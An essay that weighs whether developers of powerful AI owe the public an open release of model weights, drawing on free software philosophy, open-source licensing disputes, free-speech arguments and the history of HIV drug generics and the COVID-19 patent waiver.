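# Is There an Ethical Obligation to Make Powerful AI Open Source?

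## What a duty to release AI openly would require

An AI developer can keep a model on its own servers and sell access to it. It can also publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's answers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can then run or change the model without asking the developer. Some people think that developers of powerful AI models have a duty to publish the weights. Others reply that release cannot be undone and exposes people to dangers they never agreed to bear. Both sides draw on older disputes over software, medicines and scientific research.

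Suppose a laboratory has just finished a frontier model, meaning one about as capable as any in existence, and plans to keep the weights and charge for access through a website. If the laboratory wrongs someone by doing this, that person has a complaint against it because it has withheld something it owed them, not merely passed up a chance to help. A university researcher who wanted to study the model loses by the decision. Whether she also has a complaint depends on what the supposed duty requires, and people who argue about "open source AI" often have different things in mind.

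### What a laboratory can release

After training a model, a laboratory has the weights, the training data, the code that prepared the data and ran the training, and documents describing them. In its report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA describes two common kinds of document. Model cards set out a model's technical details, intended uses and test results, and data sheets record how the developers assembled the training data. A laboratory can publish both without releasing its weights.

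The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, distinguishes seven levels of access to AI models, from fully closed to fully open. At the first level, outsiders have no access. At the second, they can use the model only in the developer's own application, as with the image generator Midjourney. At the third, other companies' software can send requests to the model, and at the fourth, customers can fine-tune it (train it further to change its behaviour) without holding the weights. People usually call these four levels closed. The fifth level consists of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can download. The last two levels add the training data and code, first under a licence that restricts use and then with no restrictions.

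"Open source" has a stricter meaning than "downloadable", though many people use the term for any model they can download. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* comes from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software. It requires that anyone be allowed to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and that the developer supply what people need to do so. The developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It must describe all the data and, because people need the data to modify the system, share whatever it legally can. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) cites several critics who find the definition too weak because it does not require open data.

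Most downloadable models fall well short even of this. Bengio and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama models do not usually count as open source, because they have a restrictive licence and come without training code. The missing parts matter for research. Katie Steen-James, writing for the Open Source Initiative in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), gives the example of Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Because Ai2 published the full training data and saved versions of the model from different points in training, researchers could insert new information into the data and observe how the model memorised or forgot it, which they could not have done with the finished weights alone.

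Making AI open source therefore requires more than releasing its weights. Most of the moral argument is still about the weights, because releasing them lets strangers run the model and remove its safeguards.

### Why release runs only one way

A laboratory that withholds its weights can still publish them later, but it cannot undo publication. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional" for this reason. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own open-weight models.

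Withdrawing an open-weight model is difficult because users copy it and share the copies. NTIA mentions Mixtral 8x7B, which the company Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass files to one another and no single party controls distribution. Websites that host models can delete them, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can get the file from someone who saved it. Repairing a model is difficult for the same reason. When a company finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model, it fixes the model on its own servers and every user gets the fix. With an open-weight model, each user decides whether to install the new version, and a user who wants the flaw will keep the old one.

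A laboratory that is unsure whether to release a model can wait and release it later, but waiting also has permanent effects, which fall on other people. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who developed the obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and hid the instrument for more than three generations to protect their business. Forceps became standard in medicine only after the surgeon Jan Palfijn demonstrated his own version in 1723, too late to help the mothers and children who had died in the meantime.

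### Benefits, risks and the terms for them

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so most universities and small companies can work closely with advanced AI only if someone else publishes the weights. Bengio and colleagues count this access among the main benefits of release. People can adapt a downloaded model to a minority language or to a task such as medical note-taking, and can run it on their own machines without sending private data to another company. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders can check a developer's claims about its model, and that release spreads power over AI beyond a few firms and countries. The same freedom creates dangers, because users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and the developer can neither see nor stop what they do next. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken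 a model's safety training by accident. These benefits and dangers matter more as downloadable models improve, and the gap with the best closed models is now small. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year, and in August *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) put the usual lag at several months.

Economists call a good non-rival when one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* contrasts a symphony, which any number of people can enjoy, with a grain of rice, which only one person can eat. Weights are like the symphony, although the computers that run them are more like the rice. A public good, such as national defence, is both non-rival and non-excludable, which means that nobody can practically keep others from benefiting. Weights that anyone can download are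 close to being a public good, but weights on a company's private server are not one, because the company can turn people away.

An externality is a cost or benefit that a transaction brings to people who took no part in it. A factory's smoke is a negative externality for its neighbours, while a beekeeper's bees are a positive one for the orchard next door. Publishing an AI model can create both kinds. A pensioner who had no say in the release might be defrauded by a stranger using the model, or treated better by a hospital using it.

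That model would be dual use, meaning it could be used for both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. For example, a program that finds weaknesses in software can help the software's owner fix them or help a thief break in. Marginal risk is the danger a release adds to what existing technology already makes possible. If a model supplies only information that is just as easy to find with a search engine, its marginal risk is small, even if the information is alarming.

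### Four claims about release

People who favour open AI do not all believe the same thing about it. At least four claims are in circulation:

- Release is permitted: a laboratory does no wrong if it publishes its weights.
- Release is good: the world is better for it, whether or not anyone owes it.
- Release is a duty that other reasons can outweigh, which philosophers call a pro tanto duty.
- Release is a strict duty: the laboratory must publish, whatever the reasons on the other side.

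In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an article for AI Frontiers, Ben Brooks argues that powerful open models should be "permitted by default" and that restrictions should be a last resort. This is advice to regulators, and a laboratory could agree with all of it and still keep its weights. Yet Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, in a notice of the article, describes it as a case that frontier models "should be open source", which sounds much more like a judgement about what laboratories ought to do. Someone may well hold both views, but the second needs an argument beyond the case against a ban.

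In *Open Source AI Ethics*, Nous Research, a developer of open models, defends openness but grants that closed companies "have the right to exist". On this view, release is good but optional. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, and David Heyd, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), describes them as morally good although not strictly required. For example, a surgeon who spends her holidays operating without pay in a refugee camp does something admirable, but she would wrong nobody by going to the beach instead.

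A laboratory with a pro tanto duty to release its models would need a good enough reason to withhold one. Promises work the same way. Someone who has promised to meet a friend may break the promise to take an injured stranger to hospital, but not because a better invitation has arrived. The laboratory could withhold a model that would put many people in danger, but could not withhold one merely because it preferred to. It is harder to say how far the need to recover its costs would excuse it.

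Few people outright defend a strict duty to release AI openly, since it would require releasing even a model likely to help someone start an epidemic. Some use language that comes close. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), an account of a workshop, reports that some participants proposed actions that treated openness as mandatory, though a mandatory rule can still have exceptions.

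Each claim needs its own evidence. A long list of benefits supports the claim that release is good, but establishing a duty also requires showing why the laboratory owes those benefits to anyone. A single case in which release would be disastrous refutes a strict duty but not a pro tanto duty, because harm that serious can outweigh a pro tanto duty. Disproving every duty to release would not show that release is wrong.

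### Who owes what, and to whom

A duty to release AI openly could fall on someone other than the laboratory that built the model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, two philosophers at Google DeepMind, describe two schools of thought about human rights that assign such duties differently. Institutionalists look first to states, which must protect the people within their borders. When a state fails, the duty passes to whoever has the capacity to help, which may be an AI company. A state could also fulfil its duty by training and publishing its own model instead of the laboratory's. Interactionists hold that the duties bind everyone directly, including companies. But they regard duties to help as imperfect in Kant's sense, which means the duties are binding but leave some choice about how to fulfil them. A company might therefore fulfil its duty without publishing this particular model.

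One might also say that humanity as a whole owes the benefits of AI to all its members. But humanity can't release a model collectively, so in practice the duty falls on particular governments and firms, which can then dispute how much each must do. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think a well-placed party may have to do more than its share when the others do nothing.

Sometimes it is easy to tell to whom a duty to release AI would be owed. In an interview for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), someone from the National Library of Norway said the library releases everything it is allowed to because the government pays for its work. An interviewee from the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS gave a similar reason for releasing Teuken-7B, a language model that took 800,000 hours of taxpayer-funded processor time to train.

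It is less obvious whom a privately funded laboratory would owe. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest several groups. People in severe need have a claim if AI is necessary for securing their basic rights, or is the best feasible way to secure them, but only until those needs are met. Those who contributed to the knowledge and industry behind AI, from teachers to miners of rare earths, may deserve something in return. And if it is unfair that birthplace decides so much of a person's life, people born in poor countries have a claim whether or not they contributed. Who is owed affects what would fulfill the obligation. An obligation to one country's taxpayers does not obviously require a release to the whole world, and a public release cannot be limited to the people who are owed.

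Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that everyone has a pro tanto claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, but this may not be a claim to a model's weights, because they leave the means open. Free access could satisfy the claim, as could affordable products, public services, or a fund that pays out part of the profits from AI. Where a technology is dual use, they would accept limits on sharing the knowledge behind it as long as people receive the benefit through safer tools and services. Sometimes giving away a design is enough to spread its benefits. After the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, the company let other manufacturers copy it without paying royalties, and drivers around the world soon had one.

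Providing material benefit can also take more than releasing a model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use the term for goods or services that a person is in a position to use, and a farmer with no computer can't use a file of weights. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) likewise warns against equating open source with the public good, and calls for public institutions that would put open models to use. So the laboratory might still owe people this benefit after publishing everything, and it might be able to provide the benefit without publishing anything. Anyone who says that it must release the weights has to explain why it couldn't meet its obligation another way.

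## Free software: the claim that restricting a program harms its users

If developers owe people only the benefits of AI, a laboratory can keep its weights private and provide those benefits through a cheap service. The programmer Richard Stallman would not accept this, because he thinks people should control the programs they use, and no service gives them that control, however cheap. Stallman started the free software movement in 1983 and founded the non-profit Free Software Foundation two years later. "Free" refers to freedom, not price. Anyone may sell a copy of a free program, but the buyer may then change it or give copies away.

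### The cost of keeping people out

In *Why Software Should Be Free* (1992), Stallman asks who should decide whether someone who has a program may copy it for someone who wants it. He looks for the answer that is best for the public, whereas software companies usually look for the one that brings them the most profit. He counts freedom as well as material goods, and gives a user's interests the same weight as an author's.

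Stallman judges writing a program separately from restricting its use. Owners often defend their control by saying that a restricted program is better than none, but he replies that these are not the only options. Once a program exists and the work has been paid for, another copy costs almost nothing. A licence fee then moves money from one person to another without making society richer or poorer, but if it puts a user off, she loses the program and nobody gains. The restriction can therefore only reduce the program's value to society.

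Suppose 100 people want the program. It is worth 1 dollar to the first, 2 dollars to the second, and so on up to 100 dollars. If they all have copies, the program is worth 5,050 dollars to them in total. If the owner charges 50 dollars, which brings in as much as any single price could, 51 people buy it and the owner receives 2,550 dollars. The other 49 go without, and the 1,225 dollars of value they would have had, about a quarter of the total, is lost to everyone.

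Stallman argues that restricting a program does two kinds of material harm besides reducing the number of users. Users cannot adapt or repair the program, and other programmers cannot learn from it or build on it. He saw the first of these at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab, where Xerox donated a printer that ran on free software. The lab's programmers changed the software to alert everyone waiting for a printout when the paper jammed. Xerox later donated a faster printer whose software they could not change, and it often sat jammed for an hour because nobody knew. As for learning, Stallman had met bright computer science students who had never seen a large program's source code, the version that programmers write and read.

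These harms waste part of a program's value, but Stallman admits that they cannot make a useful program much worse than no program at all. He bases his harsher verdict on what he calls psychosocial harm. Someone who signs an ordinary software licence promises to refuse her neighbour a copy, and may then persuade herself that helping neighbours matters less than she had thought. In a companion essay, *Why Software Should Not Have Owners*, he says it would be wrong to refuse a friend who asks for a copy, whatever the licence terms. Stallman thinks the damage to public spirit has no upper limit. He supports this claim with anecdotes, and it is the weakest part of his case.

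Stallman compares software fees to road tolls. A city could pay for its streets with a toll booth on every corner, but the booths would slow traffic and keep poorer people off the roads. He thinks it is better to pay for roads some other way and let everyone use them. He concludes that programmers have a duty to encourage others to share, study and improve the software they write.

The comparison works only if there is another way to pay for writing the program. Suppose the program in the example cost 2,000 dollars to write. If a university pays and gives out copies, society is 3,050 dollars better off. If the owner pays and charges 50 dollars, society is 1,825 dollars better off. If the owner may not charge and no university pays, no one writes the program. Stallman accepts that people would write less software at first. But he thinks people enjoy programming enough to do it for a modest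 living, which universities, hardware makers and customers who want support could provide. This was plausible for programs that a few enthusiasts could write. But a laboratory that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on computing would need a very large funder if it gave up its fees, however enthusiastic its staff were. Drug companies make a similar objection, that sharing removes the incentive to invent.

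A fee for using an AI model on the developer's servers also differs from a licence fee, because each answer takes electricity and time on expensive chips. Stallman does not object to prices that discourage people from using up material things, and part of the fee is such a price. His argument applies to the developer's refusal to let people copy the weights and run them at their own expense.

### What a developer may keep to itself

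In *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* (2015), Stallman argues that distributing a program under restrictions is worse than keeping it private. An author who uses a program privately misses an opportunity to do good but wrongs nobody, he says. An author who distributes it under restrictions wrongs its users, because she has power over what their computers do and they cannot take it back. His objection in this essay is to that control, and hardly to wasted value. Judged by waste alone, keeping the program private would be worse, since that wastes all 5,050 dollars of its value, while charging 50 dollars for it wastes 1,225.

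On Stallman's account, users control a program only if they have four freedoms, which he numbers from zero:

- Freedom 0: to run the program as they wish, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study the source code and change it.
- Freedom 2: to give exact copies to others.
- Freedom 3: to give others copies of their modified versions.

The first two freedoms let each user control the program individually, and the last two let users control it together, since someone who cannot program can use a version a neighbour has repaired. Every copy must come with all four freedoms, but nobody is obliged to offer anyone a copy.

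A company might try to get around this by running the program for customers on its own machines instead of distributing it. Stallman regards this as equally unjust. His example is a translation website. The user sends in a text and the company's server translates it, so the company controls a job that she could have done with her own program. The company also holds her text, which a government can force it to hand over. An AI model offered through a website works in much the same way.

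On this view, a laboratory that has just finished a frontier model may publish the weights, or use the model only for its own research, without wronging anyone, but it may not sell access through a website. If it is already selling access, it could put things right either by publishing the weights or by closing the website. This falls well short of a duty to release. A university researcher who wanted to study the model would have no complaint against a laboratory that let nobody use it. A customer who relied on the website to translate letters from her grandmother would be worse off after it closed, which is hard to reconcile with the 1992 essay's concern for people who go without.

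### Programs that do harm

In his 1992 argument, Stallman assumes that it is good for people to have the program. In a footnote, he considers an exception. Lotus Marketplace was a database of personal information that its seller withdrew after public disapproval. Stallman grants that most of his argument does not apply to such a product, but he denies that this is a reason for programs to have owners. An owner would only make the product somewhat less available, and people who consider it destructive want nobody to have it.

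A dual-use AI model is a harder case, because people want a hospital to have it and a criminal not to. Suppose one of the 100 people in the example is a vandal who would use the program to do 3,000 dollars of damage to strangers' computers. If copies are free, the total benefit falls from 5,050 dollars to 2,050. Charging 50 dollars prevents the damage if the program is worth only 20 dollars to the vandal. If it is worth 80 dollars to him, he buys it and does the damage anyway, while 49 harmless people still go without, and the total benefit is only 825 dollars. Stallman is right that this sort of ownership is a poor remedy, because a price excludes people who can't or won't pay, and they are not necessarily the dangerous ones.

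An owner who runs the program on its own server can also refuse suspicious requests and close the vandal's account. If it did this perfectly and charged nothing, the other 99 people would keep nearly all of the 5,050 dollars of benefit and the strangers would keep their computers. In practice, the owner would make mistakes, and it would have to watch what everyone does, which is the kind of power Stallman objects to. Still, screening is a possible benefit of ownership that Stallman's footnote omits. When he wrote it, software came on disks and tapes, and a seller could rarely tell what a buyer did with it.

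Stallman's test in 1992 was who is helped and who is hurt across society as a whole, so people who don't use a program count as much as those who do. By that test, a developer should withhold a program if releasing it would do more harm than good and no better remedy is available. The argument from waste therefore supports at most a pro tanto duty to release software, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh.

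### Freedom to run a program for any purpose

Some developers want their licences to forbid harmful uses of their programs. Stallman, in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* (2012), argues against this. Freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose, does not exempt anyone from the law. A person who commits fraud with free software is still guilty of fraud, so a licence that also forbade fraud would add nothing. A ban on torture might add something, since governments sometimes permit torture, but a developer could enforce it only through the state's courts. American courts have dismissed lawsuits by victims of torture because the facts were secret, and Stallman expects they would dismiss the developer's lawsuit too.

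People also disagree about what is harmful. The animal rights group PETA proposed a licence forbidding the use of software to cause pain to animals with a backbone. Stallman supports medical experiments on animals and would not want to be bound by it. An operating system contains hundreds of programs by different authors, and if each author banned the uses they disapproved of, users would have to read all the licences before starting any task. Stallman thinks most users would give up and buy proprietary systems.

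He thinks even an enforceable ban would be wrong, because developers should not have this power over other people. A pen's maker is not entitled to decide what its customers write, even though someone may use a pen to write an order to torture a dissident.

The point about enforcement is a good one against licences for AI models, since a licence clause will not stop a fraudster who has downloaded the weights. It is weaker against restrictions set by a company that runs the model itself, because the company can refuse a request without going to court. The comparison with a pen is less convincing. A torturer who cannot get one pen will use another, so supplying a pen adds practically no risk. Some AI models may add just as little to what people can already do, but the comparison would fail for a model that gave a novice expert help in making a weapon.

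Stallman does leave developers one way to prevent misuse, since they have no obligation to write features that lend themselves to things they disapprove of. By the same reasoning, a laboratory could leave research on dangerous viruses out of its training data and publish the resulting model. It could also train the model to refuse certain requests, but freedom 1 would entitle users to train the refusals away.

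### The Free Software Foundation on AI

Despite these arguments, developers have released many AI models under licences that forbid harmful uses. One family, the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), also requires anyone who modifies a model to pass the restrictions on with it. The forbidden uses can include surveillance and crime prediction. The Free Software Foundation called these licences unethical in an April 2026 post, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*.

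The foundation complains that the licences do not require developers to provide what users need in order to control a model, including the training data, the settings and the source code. This is a fair criticism, but a developer could provide all of these and still forbid crime prediction. The foundation's other complaint is that the restrictions also keep people from using a program for the common good. In January 2025 it had made a related objection to Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, which, according to Slashdot, it said gave Meta powers that belong to elected lawmakers. That is a good reason to prefer laws to licences where the laws exist, but it does little to help victims where there are no such laws or where the government itself is misusing the model.

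In March 2026 the foundation urged Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and other companies that train on huge collections from the internet to give every user the complete model, along with its training data, settings and source code. Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money* explains that authors had sued Anthropic for downloading books from pirate archives to train its models. The training data apparently included *Free as in Freedom*, a book about Stallman to which the foundation holds the copyright. Its licence lets anyone use the book without payment, but requires that derived works remain free. The foundation did not sue, but said that if it ever joined such a lawsuit and found that Anthropic had violated its licence, it would ask for freedom for users as compensation, according to Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*.

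This is weak as a legal argument, because the court had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, which US copyright law allows without permission. The moral argument follows from Stallman's view that a company offering people a program must let them control it, so it does not depend on one book. The idea that AI models are built from everyone's work gives it some support. The moral argument concerns what Anthropic owes its users, but if they received the weights, freedom 2 would let them pass copies to anyone, including people who had never used Claude and people Anthropic had banned.

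The foundation's interest in control extends to safety measures. In September, *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches* (Hall, 2026) reported that the foundation was concerned about who would control the switches that shut AI systems down, and whether users would have any say.

The foundation allows for an exception. FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* quotes it as saying that some developers may have "valid moral reasons" for withholding training data, for example if the data consists of personal medical records. The foundation would still call such a system nonfree, but using it might be excusable if it did a specialised job vital to society, such as diagnosing disease. The software in the system would also have to be free, and users would have to receive the system in a form that they could train further or retrain from scratch.

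This exception is narrow, since it lets a developer withhold only the records, but the reason for it applies more widely. The foundation accepts that protecting third parties, here the patients, can matter more than giving users everything they need for full control. Stallman's exception for Lotus Marketplace also protected people whose personal information was in the product. If a threat to someone's privacy can justify withholding part of a system, it is hard to see why a threat to someone's life could not. The foundation might answer that publishing medical records exposes the patients directly, whereas a model does harm only if somebody chooses to misuse it. That is a real difference, but it would not reassure the person in danger. Two of the foundation's staff, Kooyman and Siewicz, described its position as a work in progress in *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning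 applications* (2025), and listed as an open question whether people may morally use a system whose training data is unavailable.

### What maintainers and victims could object to

The philosopher Don Goodman-Wilson argues in a HackerNoon essay from around 2019 that open source is immoral. He draws on the contractualism of T. M. Scanlon, who holds that a principle is acceptable only if nobody affected by it could reasonably reject it. Goodman-Wilson uses a test he admits is watered down, under which a choice is wrong if its justification involves treating other people as less than human. He thinks open source fails this test in its treatment of both the people who write the code and the people others harm with it.

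The first group is the maintainers, the programmers who look after open source projects, often without pay. One of them, Buster Neece, worked more or less full time on a program called AzuraCast and repeatedly had to plead with its users for money to pay his rent. Large companies use such programs for free and so spend less on engineers, which Goodman-Wilson calls theft. He argues that the maintainers' choice to give their work away is less free than it looks, because employers expect programmers to have a record of open source work.

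Stallman agrees that users have a moral obligation to support the developers of free software. But he thinks a developer who requires this support no longer deserves it, so developers should ask for donations instead. Neece asked for donations and still had trouble paying his rent. His case is a warning against imposing a duty to share without saying who will pay. It is less relevant to AI laboratories, which are often large companies and can support themselves more easily than a lone programmer can.

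The second group is people who are harmed when others use open source code. The company Chef, which sells support for an open source tool for managing computers, did business with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which used the product in running its detention camps. When this became known, a former employee, Seth Vargo, removed code he had written from the internet, which disabled Chef's products almost at once. But Chef only had to find archived copies, and Vargo's licence gave him no legal way to object. The Open Source Initiative tells developers in this position that "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too," an answer that appals Goodman-Wilson.

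Several programmers have written licences that would give developers in Vargo's position a say in how others use their code. Coraline Ada Ehmke's Hippocratic License, for example, relies on the UN's declaration of human rights. The Turing Way's *'Ethical Source'* notes that few projects have adopted such licences. Goodman-Wilson goes further and concludes that it is wrong to release any code that others could use to do evil.

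Scanlon's test does not support this. A rule against publishing anything that a wrongdoer might use would forbid spreadsheets, and people who need spreadsheets could reasonably reject it because it would do almost nothing to protect anyone. But a rule against publishing a model that would help someone start an epidemic would protect people, and those who might die could reasonably reject a principle that let laboratories publish whatever they liked. The test can also count against withholding a model. If only one company's model could diagnose a patient's illness, the patient could reasonably reject a principle that let the company withhold it merely because it preferred to.

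Scanlon considers each person's objection separately instead of adding up gains and losses. On his view, a small convenience for a million users cannot justify a grave harm to one stranger, whereas in Stallman's 1992 calculation it could if the total were large enough. His contractualism therefore protects third parties more. It is less clear what contractualism requires when a release gives each of a great many people a tiny chance of being killed, and contractualists disagree about how much weight to give that chance.

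### Code as speech

Some defenders of open AI rely on freedom of speech. In *Code is speech, and speech is free* (2023), written for the think tank Open Future, Zuzanna Warso responds to researchers who wanted governments to restrict the release of highly capable models. She argues that AI models contain and communicate ideas, and that courts have recognised computer code as a form of speech. The First Amendment protects code as speech in the United States, and Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to publish research in Europe. A government may still restrict publication, but only in proportion to the danger.

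Warso compares an open model to a book that explains how to set up a biology laboratory. The chance that some readers might make something dangerous there would not justify banning the book. But a reader has to understand the book and do the work, while a model can do some of the work for its user. Warso also thought in 2023 that the most serious fears about AI were speculative. If restrictions must be proportionate to the danger, someone has to reassess the danger as models improve.

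Even if she is right about all of this, her argument shows only that a laboratory may publish the weights, not that it owes them to anyone. A novelist is likewise free to publish her novel or leave it in a drawer, even if thousands of people would love to read it. Readers may have a right to receive what she wants to tell them, so a censor who stopped her would wrong them too, but this gives them no claim to a book she prefers to keep private.

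The liberty to publish also doesn't show that publishing is a good idea. Warso says that urging researchers to be responsible is quite different from asking governments to intervene, so she could consistently oppose a ban on releasing a model while advising the laboratory not to release it. Freedom of speech may even count against a legal duty to release, because if a model's weights are speech, a law requiring the laboratory to publish them would force it to speak.

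## HIV drugs and COVID-19 vaccines: the duty to share life-saving technology

The case for a duty to share is stronger for medicines than for most software, because someone who cannot afford HIV treatment may die, while someone who cannot repair her printer's software loses an hour. But sharing medicines also costs more, because drug companies spend heavily on research and rely on patents to earn the money back. A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to make and sell an invention, usually for 20 years.

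### HIV drugs and the Doha Declaration

In 1996, doctors learned that a combination of antiretroviral drugs could turn HIV infection from a fatal illness into a manageable one. Around 2000, only one in a thousand Africans with HIV had access to treatment, according to *Driving a decade of change* ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, 2011). A year's supply cost $10,000 to $15,000, and in most cases only the patent holders sold the drugs.

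Indian companies could make generic HIV drugs, meaning interchangeable copies, because India's patent law of 1970 did not allow patents on medicines themselves. *Does the political will exist to bring quality-assured and affordable drugs* traces their large-scale production to this law. But an agreement called TRIPS, which took effect in 1995, required every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to grant patents on medicines, though India had until 2005 to comply.

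*Accessing ARVs* (Perez-Casas, Mace and colleagues, 2001), written for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), tracked the lowest world price of one three-drug HIV combination. The brand-name version cost 10,439 dollars a year in mid-2000. In February 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered the combination to MSF for 350 dollars and to governments for 600, according to MSF's *AIDS triple therapy*. By August 2001, the brand-name version cost 712 dollars, and another Indian company, Ranbaxy, was asking 287.

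Cipla's offer does not explain all of this fall. Brand-name companies had already cut their prices to about 1,000 dollars under pressure from campaigners, at a time when Cipla was quoting 800. Generics were not always cheaper, either. Merck sold the drug efavirenz to the poorest countries for 500 dollars a year when Cipla wanted 668. But the brand-name discounts came with conditions. Merck's price depended partly on how common HIV was in a country, and it charged 920 dollars for efavirenz in moderately poor countries where fewer than 1 per cent of adults had the virus.

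Some companies also tried to keep generics out. In 1998, 41 of them and their trade body sued South Africa's government over a law meant to make cheap medicines easier to get. They dropped the case only in April 2001, after a worldwide outcry. Yale University held the patent on another HIV drug, stavudine, which its researchers had developed. In South Africa, the brand-name version cost 34 times as much as the generic, which the patent kept off the market. After students and researchers protested, Yale renegotiated its licence with the manufacturer so that developing countries could have the generic.

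In Doha in November 2001, the WTO's members agreed in the *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* (2001) that TRIPS should not stop governments from protecting public health. They also confirmed that any government may grant compulsory licences and decide on what grounds. A compulsory licence lets someone make a patented product without the owner's consent, in return for a reasonable payment. The members recognised that patents are important for developing new medicines, and that countries without drug factories might have trouble using these licences.

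Even at low prices, HIV drugs reached few patients at first. *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest* puts the price of generics in the mid-2000s at 140 dollars a year, against 500 for discounted brands, yet only 300,000 of the 6 million people who needed treatment were getting it. More people were treated once rich countries paid for drugs on a large scale, through their own programmes and through the Global Fund, which finances treatment in poor countries. By 2008, generics made up 95 per cent of the HIV drugs that donors bought, and by 2011 more than five million people in developing countries had treatment.

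### The COVID-19 patent waiver

On 2 October 2020, before any large trial had shown that a COVID-19 vaccine worked, India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend much of TRIPS during the pandemic. Their request, *Waiver from Certain Provisions of the TRIPS Agreement* (WTO, 2020), covered masks and ventilators as well as vaccines. By then, developed countries with 13 per cent of the world's population had secured 51 per cent of vaccine doses in advance, according to *From necessity to flexibility*.

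The proposal gained 65 co-sponsors and the support of more than 100 WTO members, as KnowledgeGov reported, but the WTO normally acts by consensus and a smaller group of richer countries objected. The United States came to support a waiver for vaccines only. After almost 20 months the members settled on the WTO's *Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022), which was much narrower:

| | Proposal of October 2020 | Decision of June 2022 |
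|---|---|---|
| Rights affected | Patents, copyright, industrial designs and undisclosed information | Patents |
| Products | Anything used to prevent, contain or treat COVID-19 | Vaccines |
| Who could use it | All WTO members | Developing-country members |
| Payment to the owner | None required | "Adequate remuneration" |
| Duration | Until most of the world was immune | Five years, unless extended |

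The decision added little, because governments could already grant compulsory licences. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Position Statement on the Decision of the WTO Ministerial Conference* (2022) concluded that it had not waived any intellectual property rights as such. A factory working under a compulsory licence must normally supply mostly its own country, but the main change in the decision let it export any share of its vaccines to other developing countries. Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns for access to medicines, therefore called the decision a "narrow and temporary exception to an export restriction" in *The June 17, 2022 WTO Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022).

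The decision also encouraged developing countries that already made COVID-19 vaccines to promise not to use it. The Congressional Research Service's *World Trade Organization* (2022) describes this provision as largely aimed at China. The provision discouraged the countries best able to make vaccines for everyone else from using the decision. Members were supposed to decide within six months whether to extend it to tests and treatments, but they gave up in February 2024 without agreement, according to KEI's *WTO charts a course for addressing the role of IP*.

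### What patients can claim

In 1972, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable importance. He imagined walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Wading in would muddy your clothes, but it would be wrong to walk on, and Singer thinks it would be just as wrong if the child were a stranger in another country whom you could save with as small a sacrifice.

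Suppose a company sells an HIV drug to 500,000 patients in rich countries for 10,000 dollars a year each, taking in 5 billion dollars. Another five million patients, in poor countries, cannot afford close to that price. If Cipla supplies them for 350 dollars, the company still takes in 5 billion dollars, provided that the cheap pills are not resold in rich countries. If the company stopped Cipla, many people would die and the company would gain almost nothing. Stopping Cipla is clearly wrong under Singer's principle, even in a weaker version that requires people to help only when the sacrifice is trivial.

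However, this argument only requires the company to rescue people, which it can do without letting anyone copy its drug. It could sell the drug at cost or give it away. Boehringer-Ingelheim offered to give away nevirapine for five years, though only for preventing mothers from infecting their babies. Patients need generics if they cannot count on such offers to last or to cover them.

International law provides another argument. Article 15 of the 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". In *General comment No. 25* (2020), the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the treaty, interprets these benefits to include vaccines, scientific knowledge itself and the chance to take part in research, so donating medicines would satisfy only part of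 the right.

The committee thinks states must ensure access to the applications of science that are critical to health, must prevent unreasonably high prices for essential medicines, and should use compulsory licences when necessary. Article 15 also protects authors' interests in their scientific work, but the committee denies that this makes a patent a human right. It distinguishes authors' rights under the article from most of the rights that intellectual property law grants.

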